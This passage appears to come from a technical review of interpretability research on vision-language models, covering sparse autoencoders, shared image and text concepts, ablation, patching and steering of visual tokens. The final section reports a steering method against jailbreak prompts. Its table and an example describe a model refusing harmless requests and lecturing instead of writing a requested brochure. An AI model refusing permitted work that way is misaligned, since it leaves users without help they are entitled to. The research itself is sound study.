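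The concept vectors themselves were less divided between images and text. Papadimitriou and colleagues projected the embeddings onto each vector and checked how well the result separated images from text. Many vectors, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, separated them little better than chance. The vectors for image and text concepts that were active on matching pairs also often had high cosine similarity.

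They attribute the contrast to the step that keeps only the largest activations. Suppose a concept vector for red buses has an inner product of 0.34 with captions about red buses and 0.28 with photographs of them, and only values of at least 0.30 are kept. The concept is then active on the captions and never on the photographs, so its modality score is 0, even though its vector responds almost as strongly to both. A small difference between the two groups of embeddings, such as a difference in their averages, can therefore make a concept active for only one group.

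Papadimitriou and colleagues also checked whether retraining gives the same dictionary. They trained SAEs with 4,096 elements from five random seeds, matched the elements of different runs one to one, and averaged the cosine similarities of the matched pairs. The average was 0.16 for all elements but 0.92 for the 512 with the highest energy, which carried 99% of the total energy. If those 512 kept their average in the full matching, the rest averaged only about 0.05, so rare concepts evidently hardly reproduce at all.

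The mix of training data had a similar effect. With more text, the SAE learned more text elements, while the high-energy elements stayed much the same. A plain count of shared elements therefore mostly counts rare ones that another training run would not reproduce. Weighting by energy avoids this problem, but it gives a lot of weight to a few elements that may represent little more than that the input is an image.

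### Why an SAE splits a concept that is partly shared

Let $\phi$ be the direction for "dog" in images and $\psi$ the direction for "dog" in text, both of length 1, with cosine $\rho$. If a dictionary has to represent both with one vector, the best choice is the one midway between them,

$$w = \frac{\phi + \psi}{\lVert \phi + \psi\rVert}, \qquad (w \cdot \phi)^2 = (w \cdot \psi)^2 = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}.$$

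With $\rho = 0.3$, the shared vector $w$ captures 65% of the squared length of both $\phi$ and $\psi$. For example, in two dimensions, if $\phi = (1, 0)$ and $\psi = (0.3, 0.954)$, then $w \approx (0.806, 0.592)$, and $0.806^2 \approx 0.65$. Even with $\rho = 0.9$, the shared vector loses 5%.

Two separate vectors can represent a concept's image and text directions without loss and without reducing sparsity, because a photograph of a dog needs only the image element and a caption needs only the text one. An SAE with spare elements therefore reduces its error by splitting the concept, even though a cosine of 0.3 between the two directions is far above chance in several hundred dimensions. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that, for very sparse concepts, learning all the image and text directions separately minimises the reconstruction error to leading order if the dictionary has at least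 two elements for every concept.

Shrinking the dictionary does not make the SAE use one vector for the same concept in images and text. When the dictionary has too few elements, the SAE merges the directions that are closest to each other, whatever they mean. If the image directions for "dog" and "wolf" have a cosine of 0.8, a single vector for both loses only 10% of each one's squared length. The SAE would merge them before it merged the image and text directions for "dog", which are further apart.

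A third solution describes partial sharing more faithfully. Let $r$ be the direction of $\phi - \psi$. With $\rho = 0.3$,

$$\phi = 0.806\,w + 0.592\,r, \qquad \psi = 0.806\,w - 0.592\,r.$$

A dictionary containing $w$, $r$ and $-r$ represents both directions exactly and has an element for "dog" that images and words share. But it needs three elements instead of two, and each input activates two of them instead of one, so a sparsity limit disfavors it.

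If $r$ is the same for every concept, one image element and one text element could account for the difference between the modalities, and every other element could be shared. Whether splitting is efficient therefore depends on whether images and text differ by a common offset or in a different way for each concept.

### How far apart are the two directions?

Lee and colleagues trained separate SAEs on images and text, so the two kinds of direction did not have to share one set of elements. They tested CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2 on captioned photographs from COCO. Pairs of elements with a higher correlation tended to have more similar directions, but the cosines did not cluster near 1 even for pairs with a correlation of at least 0.8. Two elements for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine of 0.58, and two for policemen had a cosine of 0.50. Larger versions of the four models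 showed the same pattern.

On this evidence, images and text in CLIP-type models share much, but not all, of the direction for a concept. A cosine of 0.58 is far too high for unrelated directions in an embedding space of this size, and a single shared vector would capture 79% of each.

However, some of the difference may come from the SAEs. Two SAEs trained on the same text with different seeds would also give cosines below 1, and the main results don't include this comparison. The omission is serious because Papadimitriou and colleagues found that rare elements have low stability. The image and text SAEs may also divide concepts differently. An image element could respond to players on a field while its text partner responds to the word "baseball", and their directions would differ even if the embedding model used the same direction for each of those concepts in images and text.

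Lee and colleagues also give a proof that if there is a gap between matched image and text embeddings, at least one concept has different directions in the two modalities. The proof assumes that an image and its caption contain the same concepts in the same amounts. Without this assumption, the gap could come from an extra component in every image embedding, such as "this is an image", even if "dog" and "baseball" each had the same direction in both modalities.

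Their practical solution is to keep the two SAEs separate and renumber the text elements so that each has the same index as a correlated image element. They choose the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation, which leaves the concept vectors unchanged. They then tested whether the activations of an image resembled those of its caption. On CLIP embeddings, with the same total number of parameters for every method, the results were:

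| Method | Reconstruction error | Correct caption ranked first (%) | Correct image ranked first (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE for both | 0.090 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 15.7 |
| With Iso-Energy loss | 0.091 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 13.0 |
| With group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 26.6 |
| Separate SAEs, then matched | 0.089 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 25.1 |

The middle rows show two training objectives that reward shared elements. Matching after training gave much better retrieval than any version with a common dictionary, which suggests that many image and text concepts correspond. But the matching uses only co-activation and would work just as well if corresponding vectors were perpendicular, so the result doesn't show whether images and text use the same vectors.

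### Rewarding shared elements

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training objective to favour shared elements. They worked on pooled embeddings from CLIP and from CLAP, a similar model for audio and text. For a matched pair with activations $c$ and $d$, they add the penalty

$$\lambda\sum_k \sqrt{c_k^2 + d_k^2}.$$

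If the image and the caption each have one active element with an activation of 1, the sum is 2 when the elements differ but only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ when they are the same. During training, the full method also hides the same random subset of elements for both members of a pair, which leaves the same elements available to both. Each modality has its own offset, which can account for a constant difference between images and text.

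More elements then responded to both modalities, and fewer were dead. Kaushik and colleagues tested the activations by assigning each image to the class whose name had the most similar activations. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, rose from 65.7% with an ordinary TopK SAE to 84.2%, compared with 91.6% for the original CLIP embeddings. On ImageNet it rose from 30.3% to 37.3%, still far below CLIP's 68.6%. Accuracy at recognising musical genres from audio rose from 37.6% to 67.2%, or to 70.5% without the random hiding, compared with 71.0% for the original embeddings.

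The change also affects labels. Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect blonde hair in CLIP embeddings and found the concept vectors that contributed most to it. They named each vector after the word or phrase with the closest text embedding. The ordinary SAE's list included "polar bear" and "cactus", while the new SAE's list had several phrases such as "blonde woman". They attribute the odd names to the split dictionary, because the nearest text embedding may be a poor guide to the meaning of a vector that represents only images.

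Lee and colleagues support the approach with a theorem. If a dictionary divided completely by modality can represent $n$ matched pairs, a larger dictionary exists in which the two members of every pair share some activation. However, the larger dictionary may need $n$ extra elements, one for every pair. For the roughly 2.8 million captioned images they used, that would mean up to 2.8 million more elements, each made for a single pair instead of a general concept. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a compact shared dictionary exists.

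### Equal energy in both modalities

In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) assume that a truly shared concept has the same average squared activation in images as in text. They call this the Iso-Energy Assumption. They study pooled embeddings from six CLIP-type models and leave open whether the results hold for models that generate text.

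Equal energy alone would be weak evidence, just as a modality score of 0.5 is. Their training loss is more demanding. It rewards an element for being active on an image and its matching caption together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} - \frac{\beta}{b}\sum_{n=1}^{b} c^{(n)}\cdot d^{(n)},$$

where $c^{(n)}$ and $d^{(n)}$ are the activations for pair $n$, scaled to length 1, and $b$ is the number of pairs in a batch. The SAE itself uses matching pursuit, which picks elements one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next.

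With this loss, most elements responded to both images and text, and a few high-energy ones responded to only one. Dhimoïla and colleagues interpret the high-energy elements as constant biases that mark an embedding as an image or a text. Removing the single-modality elements nearly closed the gap between image and text embeddings. Their interpretation, if correct, would also explain why weighting by energy made the split look so sharp in the earlier study.

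They also estimated how much of the alignment between matched pairs came from shared elements relative to single-modality ones. In the smaller CLIP model, this ratio rose from 0.33 with an ordinary SAE to 4.23 with the new loss. In the other five models, it rose by a factor of between 1.6 and 3.9, so the paper's description of a more than tenfold increase across models is true only of the smaller CLIP model.

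In a more direct test, they removed the single-modality elements and measured how much retrieval worsened. In the smaller CLIP model, recall fell by 0.224 with the ordinary SAE and by 0.125 with the new one. In the other five models, it fell by at most 0.04 even with the ordinary SAE. That SAE, which uses matching pursuit, had apparently already put most of the information needed for retrieval in those five models into shared elements. This is hard to reconcile with the nearly complete split that Papadimitriou and colleagues found, although the two studies used different types of SAE. The choice of SAE may therefore matter as much as the extra loss term.

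### What a reward for sharing can prove

Lee and colleagues analysed both losses for a single concept whose image and text directions have a cosine $\rho$ between 0 and 1. With the Iso-Energy loss, the SAE merges the two directions as soon as the weight exceeds

$$\lambda^* = \frac{2(1 - \rho)}{1 + \rho}.$$

The threshold is 1.08 for $\rho = 0.3$ and close to 2 for almost perpendicular directions, so a large enough weight produces a "shared" element even from nearly unrelated directions. The group-sparse loss has a similar threshold, but too large a weight switches the concept off. With $\rho = 0.3$ and activations of 1, the SAE merges the directions only for weights between about 0.81 and 1.14.

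So the number of shared elements by itself mainly reflects how strongly the objective rewards them. The change in reconstruction error is more informative. If sharing barely increases the error, the data are at least compatible with common directions. Lee and colleagues' comparison gives mixed evidence. The group-sparse loss increased the error from 0.090 to 0.105, while the Iso-Energy loss hardly changed it but also didn't improve retrieval.

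Dhimoïla and colleagues had better results, with little loss in reconstruction. The share of variance explained fell from 0.859 to 0.837 in the smaller CLIP model and by at most 0.012 in the others. The loss was small partly because they chose the weight to keep it below 0.05. But the weight was only about 0.0001. In Lee and colleagues' formula, a weight that small would merge only directions with a cosine above 0.9999. This comparison is rough because the formula ignores interactions between concepts and the scaling of the activations. Still, if such a small weight changes the dictionary so much, many dictionaries probably reconstruct the embeddings about equally well, and reconstruction alone does not determine which concepts are shared.

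Two experiments on artificial data, where the right answer is known, gave different results on whether an ordinary SAE splits concepts that are truly shared. When the image and text directions were identical, Dhimoïla and colleagues' ordinary SAE recovered the true pattern of activations with an accuracy of 0.29, and the new loss raised this to 0.52. When the directions differed, both versions reached about 0.82, so at that weight the loss didn't seem to create false shared concepts. Lee and colleagues found that, with identical directions, their ordinary SAE did better than two separate ones, and they conclude that it can represent a shared concept with a single element. The experiments used different types of SAE and generated their data differently, so it remains unclear when an ordinary SAE fails to find truly shared concepts.

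### Visual tokens and word tokens in Qwen2.5-VL

Liao and colleagues trained SAEs on visual and word tokens together at layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. To make elements follow whole objects instead of scattered patches, they grouped patches that attend strongly to each other and lie close together into regions. They then added two penalties, one that discourages an element from being active in several regions of an image and one that limits how many elements each region uses. Both apply only to visual tokens, so this objective does not directly reward using the same elements for images and words.

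To label an element, a multimodal model describes the image regions that activate it, and a language model summarises these descriptions. The language model also summarises the words that activate the element, taken from captions of the same images, and then judges whether the two summaries agree. The table gives percentages for the ordinary SAE and then for the structured one. The last column is the product of the other two, so it estimates the share of labelled elements whose image and word labels match.

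| Layer | Labelled for both images and words | Of these, labels agree | Labelled for both and in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2 → 72.1 | 29.4 → 33.7 | 22.7 → 24.3 |
| 10 | 77.0 → 48.2 | 32.7 → 36.6 | 25.2 → 17.6 |
| 15 | 68.1 → 40.4 | 32.2 → 34.8 | 21.9 → 14.1 |
| 20 | 65.6 → 54.9 | 30.8 → 31.9 | 20.2 → 17.5 |

Liao and colleagues emphasise that agreement rose at every layer. But far fewer elements had labels for both modalities, so the share of elements with matching labels rose only at layer 5 and fell at the other three layers. The structured SAE seems to have made many doubtful shared elements purely visual, along with some whose labels had matched.

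Responding to both images and text is poor evidence that an element represents the same concept in both. Most elements of the ordinary SAE responded to both, but their image and text labels agreed less than a third of the time. In the structured SAE, one element responded to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text, and another responded to city skylines in images and to descriptions of Pomeranians. Other elements did have matching concepts, such as one for dogs with their tongues out. With up to 256 active elements per token, many activations may be weak, and an element could respond to an unrelated word because their directions overlap slightly.

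The ordinary SAE's 20–25% is much higher than the roughly 5% of labelled elements in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, but the studies used different models and different tests of agreement. Interpreting either figure would require a chance level based on mismatched labels.

The penalties hardly affected reconstruction, and both SAEs explained more than 99% of the variance at every layer. But at layer 10, 77% of the elements in one SAE were labelled for both modalities, compared with 48% in the other. As with the pooled embeddings, equally accurate dictionaries can lead to very different conclusions about how much images and words share.

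### A property of the model or of the SAE?

The evidence suggests that the split between image and word concepts comes partly from the model and partly from the SAE. Separate SAEs for CLIP-type models find similar but not identical directions, which points to a real difference in the model. However, an ordinary SAE turns a partial difference into two apparently unrelated elements, and the step that discards small activations can do this even when the concept vector responds to both modalities. The nearly complete split in activations therefore exaggerates any difference in the model.

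The geometric argument also applies to visual tokens, because it depends only on directions and reconstruction error. The measured cosines do not carry over, because a CLIP-type model learns to bring each image close to its caption, whereas a multimodal language model has no such objective for individual patches. However, its layers process both kinds of token with the same weights, and *Line of Sight* reports that representations become more shared in deeper layers. Co-activation is also harder to define for visual tokens, since a patch showing a dog's ear has no caption of its own. One could pair the patch with words from a description of that region, or average the activations over a labelled object.

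The most useful test for separating the two readings would repeat Lee and colleagues' comparison with two SAEs trained on the same modality from different seeds. If text elements matched by co-activation had an average cosine of 0.95, and image–text pairs reached only 0.55, most of the difference would come from the model. If the text pairs also reached only 0.6, the difference would come mainly from SAE training. The comparison should include only elements that are common in both modalities, because rare ones are too unstable to be informative.

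One could also subtract each text vector from its matched image vector and compare the differences across concepts. If the differences all point in roughly the same direction, a common offset explains them, and a dictionary could use a few elements for modality and share the rest between images and text. If the direction varies from concept to concept, images and text use partly different vectors.

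For objectives that reward sharing, researchers could run a control by training the same SAE with the captions shuffled, so that each image is paired with an unrelated text. Any shared elements that still appear would be a product of the reward. Researchers could also increase the reward's weight gradually and record the reconstruction error for each concept. If a concept merges at a very low weight with almost no extra error, its image and text directions were probably close to begin with. If it merges only at a high weight and loses a third of its squared length, the split probably reflected a real difference between the directions.

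## Interventions on visual tokens

A dictionary may show which concepts a visual token contains, but not whether the model uses them. To find out, researchers change the token while the model is running and compare the answers. Ablation, patching and steering are the basic ways to do it:

$$\text{ablation: } h_i \leftarrow \bar h, \qquad \text{patching: } h_i^{(l)}(x) \leftarrow h_i^{(l')}(x'), \qquad \text{steering: } h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha s.$$

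Ablation replaces token $i$ with an uninformative vector, such as the average $\bar h$ of many visual tokens. If the model then fails to find the dog, it needed something in that token. Finding the dog anyway doesn't show that the token lacked relevant information, because other tokens may contain the same information.

Patching replaces a visual token's vector with one from another image $x'$, or from another layer $l'$ of the same run. If replacing a token in a photograph of a dog with one from a photograph of a cat changes the answer to "cat", that position, at that layer, must contain information that distinguishes the two animals and that later layers use. But patching also transfers everything else in the cat's token, so it locates information without isolating a concept vector.

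Steering adds a chosen vector $s$ with strength $\alpha$, so it can test one direction at a time. An effect shows that later layers respond to $s$, but the model may not rely on $s$ without steering.

Any of these changes can put the model in a state that it never reaches without intervention. Overwriting tokens with zeros is an extreme case. In a model like Vicuna, a zero vector produces an attention score of zero, which still receives a share of the softmax. If one informative token has a score of 2 and 576 zeroed tokens have scores of 0, the informative token gets $e^2/(e^2 + 576) \approx 1.3\%$ of the attention. The model could then fail because the zeros dilute its attention, rather than because it lacks the information the tokens contained.

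### Removing the tokens over an object

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) used ablation to find where LLaVA-1.5 stores information about an object. The information might be in the tokens over the object or in register tokens, which are background patches with unusually long vectors that seem to summarise the whole image.

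They chose COCO photographs with few annotated objects and a single small target. They kept only those in which the model recognised the target in the original photograph and missed it when noise covered it. Without the second condition, a model that guesses "mouse" because the photograph contains a keyboard would appear unaffected by the ablation. They then replaced selected tokens with the average visual token from 50,000 ImageNet images, which keeps the vectors at a normal length. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that became wrong after the replacement in three tasks: describing the image, saying whether the object was there, and answering a question such as "What is on the bed?"

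| Tokens replaced (average number) | Description | Yes or no | Specific question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the object (12.6) | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| Object and adjacent tokens (33.4) | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| Object and two rings of neighbours (60) | 76.9 | 64.1 | 92.2 |
| Register tokens (3.1) | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Most important by gradient (40) | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Random (40) | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
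| Random (250) | 24.4 | 0.0 | 16.7 |

Removing 40 random tokens hardly affects the answers, while removing 33 tokens on and around the object makes most of them wrong. The damage therefore depends on which tokens are removed, and the register tokens don't hold the only copy of the information about the object. Although 4,318 images passed the filter, the first two columns probably rest on only about 40, because every percentage in them is a multiple of 1/39 or 1/41. A difference of 28 images against one is still clear, and a second model, LLaVA-Phi, gave similar results.

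The images were selected so that covering the object with noise always made the model fail. Replacing the tokens directly over the object, as in the first row, made it fail in only a third of the descriptions. The encoder had presumably already copied some information about the object into neighbouring patches, so a lens that finds "dog" in a patch of grass next to a dog may be correct.

Two papers from 2026 apply the same procedure to newer questions. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* finds that, in three models, replacing object tokens hurts performance more than replacing the same number of random or gradient-selected tokens, and that it impairs locating an object more than naming it. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* replaces the tokens of both objects in questions about spatial relations, and shrinks or widens the masks by one token to allow for leakage at the edges.

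Neo and colleagues also left the tokens in place and blocked attention from them to the last position of the prompt, where the answer appears. Blocking attention from the object tokens and those adjacent to them in layers 1–10 changed nothing. Blocking it in layers 15–24 left 82% of the correct answers intact, and blocking it in all layers left 67%. Replacing the same tokens had left only about 13% on these questions. Much of the information must therefore reach the answer indirectly, through the words of the question or through other patches. One suggested route, a summary in the last row of visual tokens, seems unlikely because blocking attention into that row had no effect.

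The content that LogitLens decodes from a visual token does not always affect the model's description. In one example from the same paper, some background tokens in a picture of apples decoded to numbers that might be the count. When Neo and colleagues ablated those tokens, the description stayed the same. The numbers also reappeared at the ablated positions in later layers, so the language model had apparently produced them itself.

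### Different components for pictures and text

Earlier sections compared the vectors for images and words. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared the components that process them, to see whether images and words are "shared" in the strictest sense of going through the same computation. They built five tasks, each with matching image and text versions. In the counting task, for example, the model is asked "How many bananas are there?" about either a picture of objects or a list of their names. The other four tasks covered arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene. The models were Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B.

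A component here is an attention head or a single MLP neuron at a particular position. For each prompt, the researchers picked a second prompt with a different answer, such as five bananas instead of three. They estimated how far the model's preference for the right answer would shift if one component produced its output from the second prompt instead. They then kept the highest-scoring components as the task's circuit, and tested it by giving all the *other* components their outputs from the second prompt. With $D$ as the score for the right answer minus the score for the wrong one,

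$$F = \frac{D_{\text{circuit}} - D_{\text{none}}}{D_{\text{full}} - D_{\text{none}}}.$$

If $D$ is 4 in the full model, −3 when every component gets the wrong input, and 2.9 when only the circuit gets the right input, then $F = 5.9/7 \approx 0.84$. They used the smallest circuit with $F$ above 0.8, which on average contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for images.

After correction for chance, the image and text circuits shared 18% of their components on average. The overlap was almost zero at the image or list positions, 12% at the question and 38% at the last position. The overlap at the question is surprisingly low, since its words are nearly identical in the two versions.

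These percentages slightly understate how much the circuits share. The measure is intersection over union, so circuits of unequal size can't reach 100%. For example, a circuit with 7% of the components that lies entirely inside one with 15% would score 47%. Even two circuits for the same text task would probably not match perfectly if they were found from different prompts.

Separate components can still do equivalent work. Nikankin and colleagues swapped the parts of the text and image circuits that handle the question, and both circuits worked nearly as well as before. Swapping the parts at the last position had the same result. When they swapped the parts that handle the image or the list, performance fell to the level of random components. The swap itself may have caused some of this drop. No word in a list corresponds to a particular patch, so the researchers had to switch on each transplanted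 component at every position of the image or list. Still, the contrast suggests that pictures and text need different processing at first and equivalent processing once the information has reached the question.

### Sending visual tokens through the layers twice

All three models did better with text than with images. Nikankin and colleagues suspected that visual tokens come to resemble the matching text too late, after the question tokens have already drawn information from the image. They tested this with back-patching. They run the model on an image and record the visual tokens' vectors in a late layer. They then run the same prompt again with those vectors written into an early layer, so that the question tokens can attend to them in the layers that follow.

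Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap between images and text. Pixtral gained 17.8 points on the mood of a scene, but no model gained more than 2.4 points on facts about people and landmarks.

Back-patched tokens also pass through the middle layers a second time, so extra computation might explain the gain. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text prompts, which gave smaller gains in about 79% of cases. But accuracy on text started higher, so it had less room to rise. The gains are also for the best combination of source layer, destination layer and number of layers. The search covers 585 combinations for a model with 28 layers, and the best of so many would look good partly by luck. The text control went through a similar search, so comparing the two gains is fairer than using the raw gain alone. The experiment shows that the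 model can use late visual states in early layers, and it is a reasonable guess that those states help because they resemble words.

### A single gate in natively multimodal models

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that attach a vision encoder to a language model. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compared such models with Chameleon and Emu3, which learned from images and text together from the start and can generate both. These two models represent an image as a series of codes from a fixed set. As in the other models, an end-of-image token separates the image from the text after it.

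The researchers blocked the text's attention either to the end-of-image token alone or to all the patches before it (higher scores are better):

| Model | Attention blocked | VQAv2 | COCO captions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | None | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| | All patches | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Emu3 | None | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
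| | All patches | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | None | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| | All patches | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

In Chameleon, the end-of-image token matters more than all the image patches together. It collects information from the patches in the first layers, and the text tokens then get that information from it. The effect is weaker in Emu3, which depends more on the patches on VQAv2, a test of questions about photographs. LLaVA-OneVision hardly depends on the end-of-image token.

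LLaVA's score of 0.00 on VQAv2 is suspicious, though, because the test contains many yes-or-no questions and a model without access to the image would still get some of them right. Cutting all the text off from all the patches probably broke the model's ability to answer at all, so the drop reflects more than the loss of visual information.

Patching gives more specific evidence. Serra and colleagues took the end-of-image vector from the run for a photograph of one animal and wrote it into the run for another. At the best layers, Chameleon then preferred the patched-in animal to the original in about 90% of cases, and Emu3 did so in 75%. The same patch had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision. A natural vector from another run is less likely to cause general damage, and such damage would be unlikely to make the model name the patched-in animal.

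The gate isn't necessary. When the researchers fine-tuned Emu3 with the end-of-image token hidden from the text, it learned to pass the information through other tokens and recovered most of its accuracy. They suggest that the gate arises from training on both modalities from scratch, from having to generate images, and from image codes that describe local appearance more than meaning. Janus and VILA-U also generate images but start from a trained language model, and they have no such gate, so generating images isn't enough by itself to produce one. The other two causes occur together in Chameleon and Emu3, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

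This changes which vector concept-based methods should decompose. In Chameleon and Emu3, the patches lose much of their information about the main object after about layer 10, while the end-of-image token keeps it. A dictionary for patches in later layers would mostly describe vectors with little influence on the answer. The result also counts against the idea in *Mind the Gap No More* that using one vocabulary for images and text removes the gap between them. In Chameleon, image and text vectors had a median cosine below 0.1 at every layer, while in LLaVA-OneVision the median rose from 0.2 to 0.5.

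### From tokens to circuits of concepts

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a more precise way to test a concept in Gemma-3-4B than replacing a whole token. The method uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input. Replacing the MLPs with transcoders gives an approximate copy of the model in which every MLP step consists of elements that a person can try to label.

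For a given prompt, the method estimates how much a source element $s$ contributes to a target $t$ in a later layer:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source, and $w_{s\to t}$ measures how strongly the source's output vector affects the target, with the rest of the network frozen at its values for this prompt. For example, if an element for floppy ears has an activation of 3 on some patch, and its weight to an element for dogs at the last position is 0.2, it contributes 0.6 to the dog element. The method discards negligible links, and human experts work out a circuit from the remaining links.

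With a similar method, *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that nouns and adjectives in captions depend on a small subset of image regions, which agrees with the ablations by Neo and colleagues. But a traced circuit describes the approximate copy of the model, and because the calculation holds attention fixed, it can't explain why the word attended to that patch. Circuits are a good source of predictions, but these still have to be tested in the original model, for example by turning off the "floppy ears" element and checking that "dog" becomes less likely.

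### Steering by ImageNet class

*Line of Sight* tests directions in the visual tokens of LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which combines CLIP with Vicuna. The researchers first trained linear probes to predict each photograph's ImageNet class from its average visual token. Across the language model's layers, the probes did about as well as classifiers built directly on self-supervised vision encoders.

They then tested whether the model uses this information. For a pair of classes such as hen and pizza, the steering vector is the difference between the class averages,

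$$s = \operatorname{mean}(\bar h \mid \text{pizza}) - \operatorname{mean}(\bar h \mid \text{hen}),$$

where $\bar h$ is the average visual token of one photograph. They added $\alpha s$ to every visual token of a hen photograph at one layer and asked the model what the image showed, what the thing was for and where one might find it. The main text describes 50 vectors from random pairs of classes, while the appendix gives 200 pairs. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer for steering (how far it had moved to the new class) and for coherence. Human raters largely agreed with both ratings.

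The vectors gradually moved the model's answers towards the target class. As the strength increased, the description of a live chicken became one of a roast chicken and then of a pizza. Two lions became two people in lion costumes, then two people with backpacks. Steering a photograph of hay bales towards pizza produced a description of a picnic, which kept the outdoor setting. Some questions named both classes and so gave the model the target word, but random vectors did far worse under the same conditions. Unlike the probe results, these results are evidence that later layers respond to the direction.

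The meaning of the direction is less certain. Photographs of pizza show tables, plates and close-up views more often than photographs of hens do. The difference of averages includes these features too, so it represents typical pizza photographs more than pizza itself.

### Do visual tokens stop mattering after layer 12?

Steering had less effect in deeper layers. The researchers suspected that the model no longer uses visual tokens there, and tested this by setting all of them to zero at one layer. This was catastrophic in early layers but had a negligible effect after layer 12. They concluded that the image information has moved to the text positions by then.

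However, they measured the effect by coherence, which is a poor measure of accuracy. A model that lost the visual information about a lion halfway through could still get a full score for a coherent description of a dog. Coherence can also fall for reasons other than losing the image. A model that only lacks a picture should still be able to write grammatical sentences, so some of the early collapse is probably general damage from the zeros.

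Neo and colleagues measured how blocking attention affected answer accuracy, which in LLaVA-1.5 fell most when they blocked layers 15–24. That model also uses a Vicuna language model, but the questions were different. Steering weakens with depth partly because fewer layers remain to act on the change. Together, the experiments support a gradual transfer in which much of the information leaves the object's tokens early, but the model still uses those tokens well after layer 12.

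### Twenty elements in place of a vector

Steering vectors come from labelled classes. To test whether a dictionary learned without labels contains the same directions, the researchers trained SAEs on images and captions together at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. Each SAE had about 32,000 elements, with an average of five active per token. The researchers then searched for a small set of elements whose weighted sum, with negative weights allowed, points in the same direction as a given steering vector.

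A weighted sum of fewer than 100 dictionary elements closely matched the original vector, while random vectors were much harder to approximate. A sum of only 20 elements had most of the original vector's effect on the model's answers. Elements with positive weights were active on photographs of the target class, and elements with negative weights were active on photographs of the original class. A class is therefore a combination of perhaps ten dictionary elements, and these elements could be properties such as feathers or melted cheese.

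The steering experiment shows that the part of $s$ the 20 elements miss has little influence on the answer. It doesn't show that the model itself builds "pizza" from these elements, because any sum that points nearly the same way as $s$ will steer in nearly the same way, whatever its elements. Testing this would require removing some of the elements from a real photograph of a pizza and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

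The researchers also replaced tokens with their SAE reconstructions and ran the model on three benchmarks of questions about images. Reconstructing only the visual tokens lowered accuracy slightly. Reconstructing all tokens lowered accuracy to near chance, and the model stopped giving coherent answers. They attribute this to the training data, which consisted mainly of captions with simple instructions, while the benchmarks have complex multiple-choice questions.

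That is a plausible reason for the failure on text, but the success on visual tokens may not mean that the SAE reconstructs them well. If the model barely uses visual tokens after layer 12, as the same study argues, even a poor reconstruction at layer 16 or 20 would do little harm. A better test of whether the SAE preserves the information the model uses would be to compare its reconstructions with a baseline that replaces every visual token with the average visual token at the same layer. Reconstruction at layer 8 is more demanding, because the model has yet to read most of the information it takes from the visual tokens.

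### How strong should a change be?

A steering vector may be too weak to have an effect even if its direction matters, or so strong that it produces effects unrelated to its direction. Reporting a single strength hides these problems, so *Line of Sight* plots steering against coherence over a range of strengths. Comparison with random vectors of the same length also helps test whether the direction matters, especially when the intervention is meant to remove something from a description. Zhang and colleagues' clamping experiments would be easier to interpret with both a range of strengths and a random-vector comparison.

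One remedy is to set the strength according to how much of a concept the token already contains. Luo, Yang and colleagues, in *DACO*, did this to stop multimodal models from giving harmful answers. They collected captioned images for about 15,000 concepts from a dictionary of English, computed a vector for each, and used these vectors as the starting point for training an SAE. A larger model rated concepts as desirable or undesirable. The researchers then selected the SAE elements closest to the average of each group and changed the activations:

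$$\hat h = h - \sum_{k \in \text{undesirable}} c_k u_k + \gamma \sum_{k \in \text{desirable}} u_k.$$

The first sum is zero if the token contains no undesirable concepts. The usual method, by contrast, adds and subtracts the same 20 vectors on every prompt. Results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as proportions, were:

| Method | Safety against jailbreak prompts | Accuracy on MMMU | Harmless requests refused |
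|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.543 | 0.546 | 0.09 |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 0.622 | 0.516 | 0.22 |
| Fixed vectors | 0.675 | 0.441 | 0.18 |
| Curated concept vectors, no SAE | 0.752 | 0.496 | 0.12 |
| DACO | 0.841 | 0.521 | 0.11 |

DACO made the model safer than the fixed vectors did and reduced its general ability less, as measured by MMMU, a test of multiple-choice questions with images. In one example, a user asked for a brochure about a beach and included a picture with a cigarette in it. With the fixed vectors, the model lectured about smoking and wrote no brochure, while with DACO it wrote one after a short warning.

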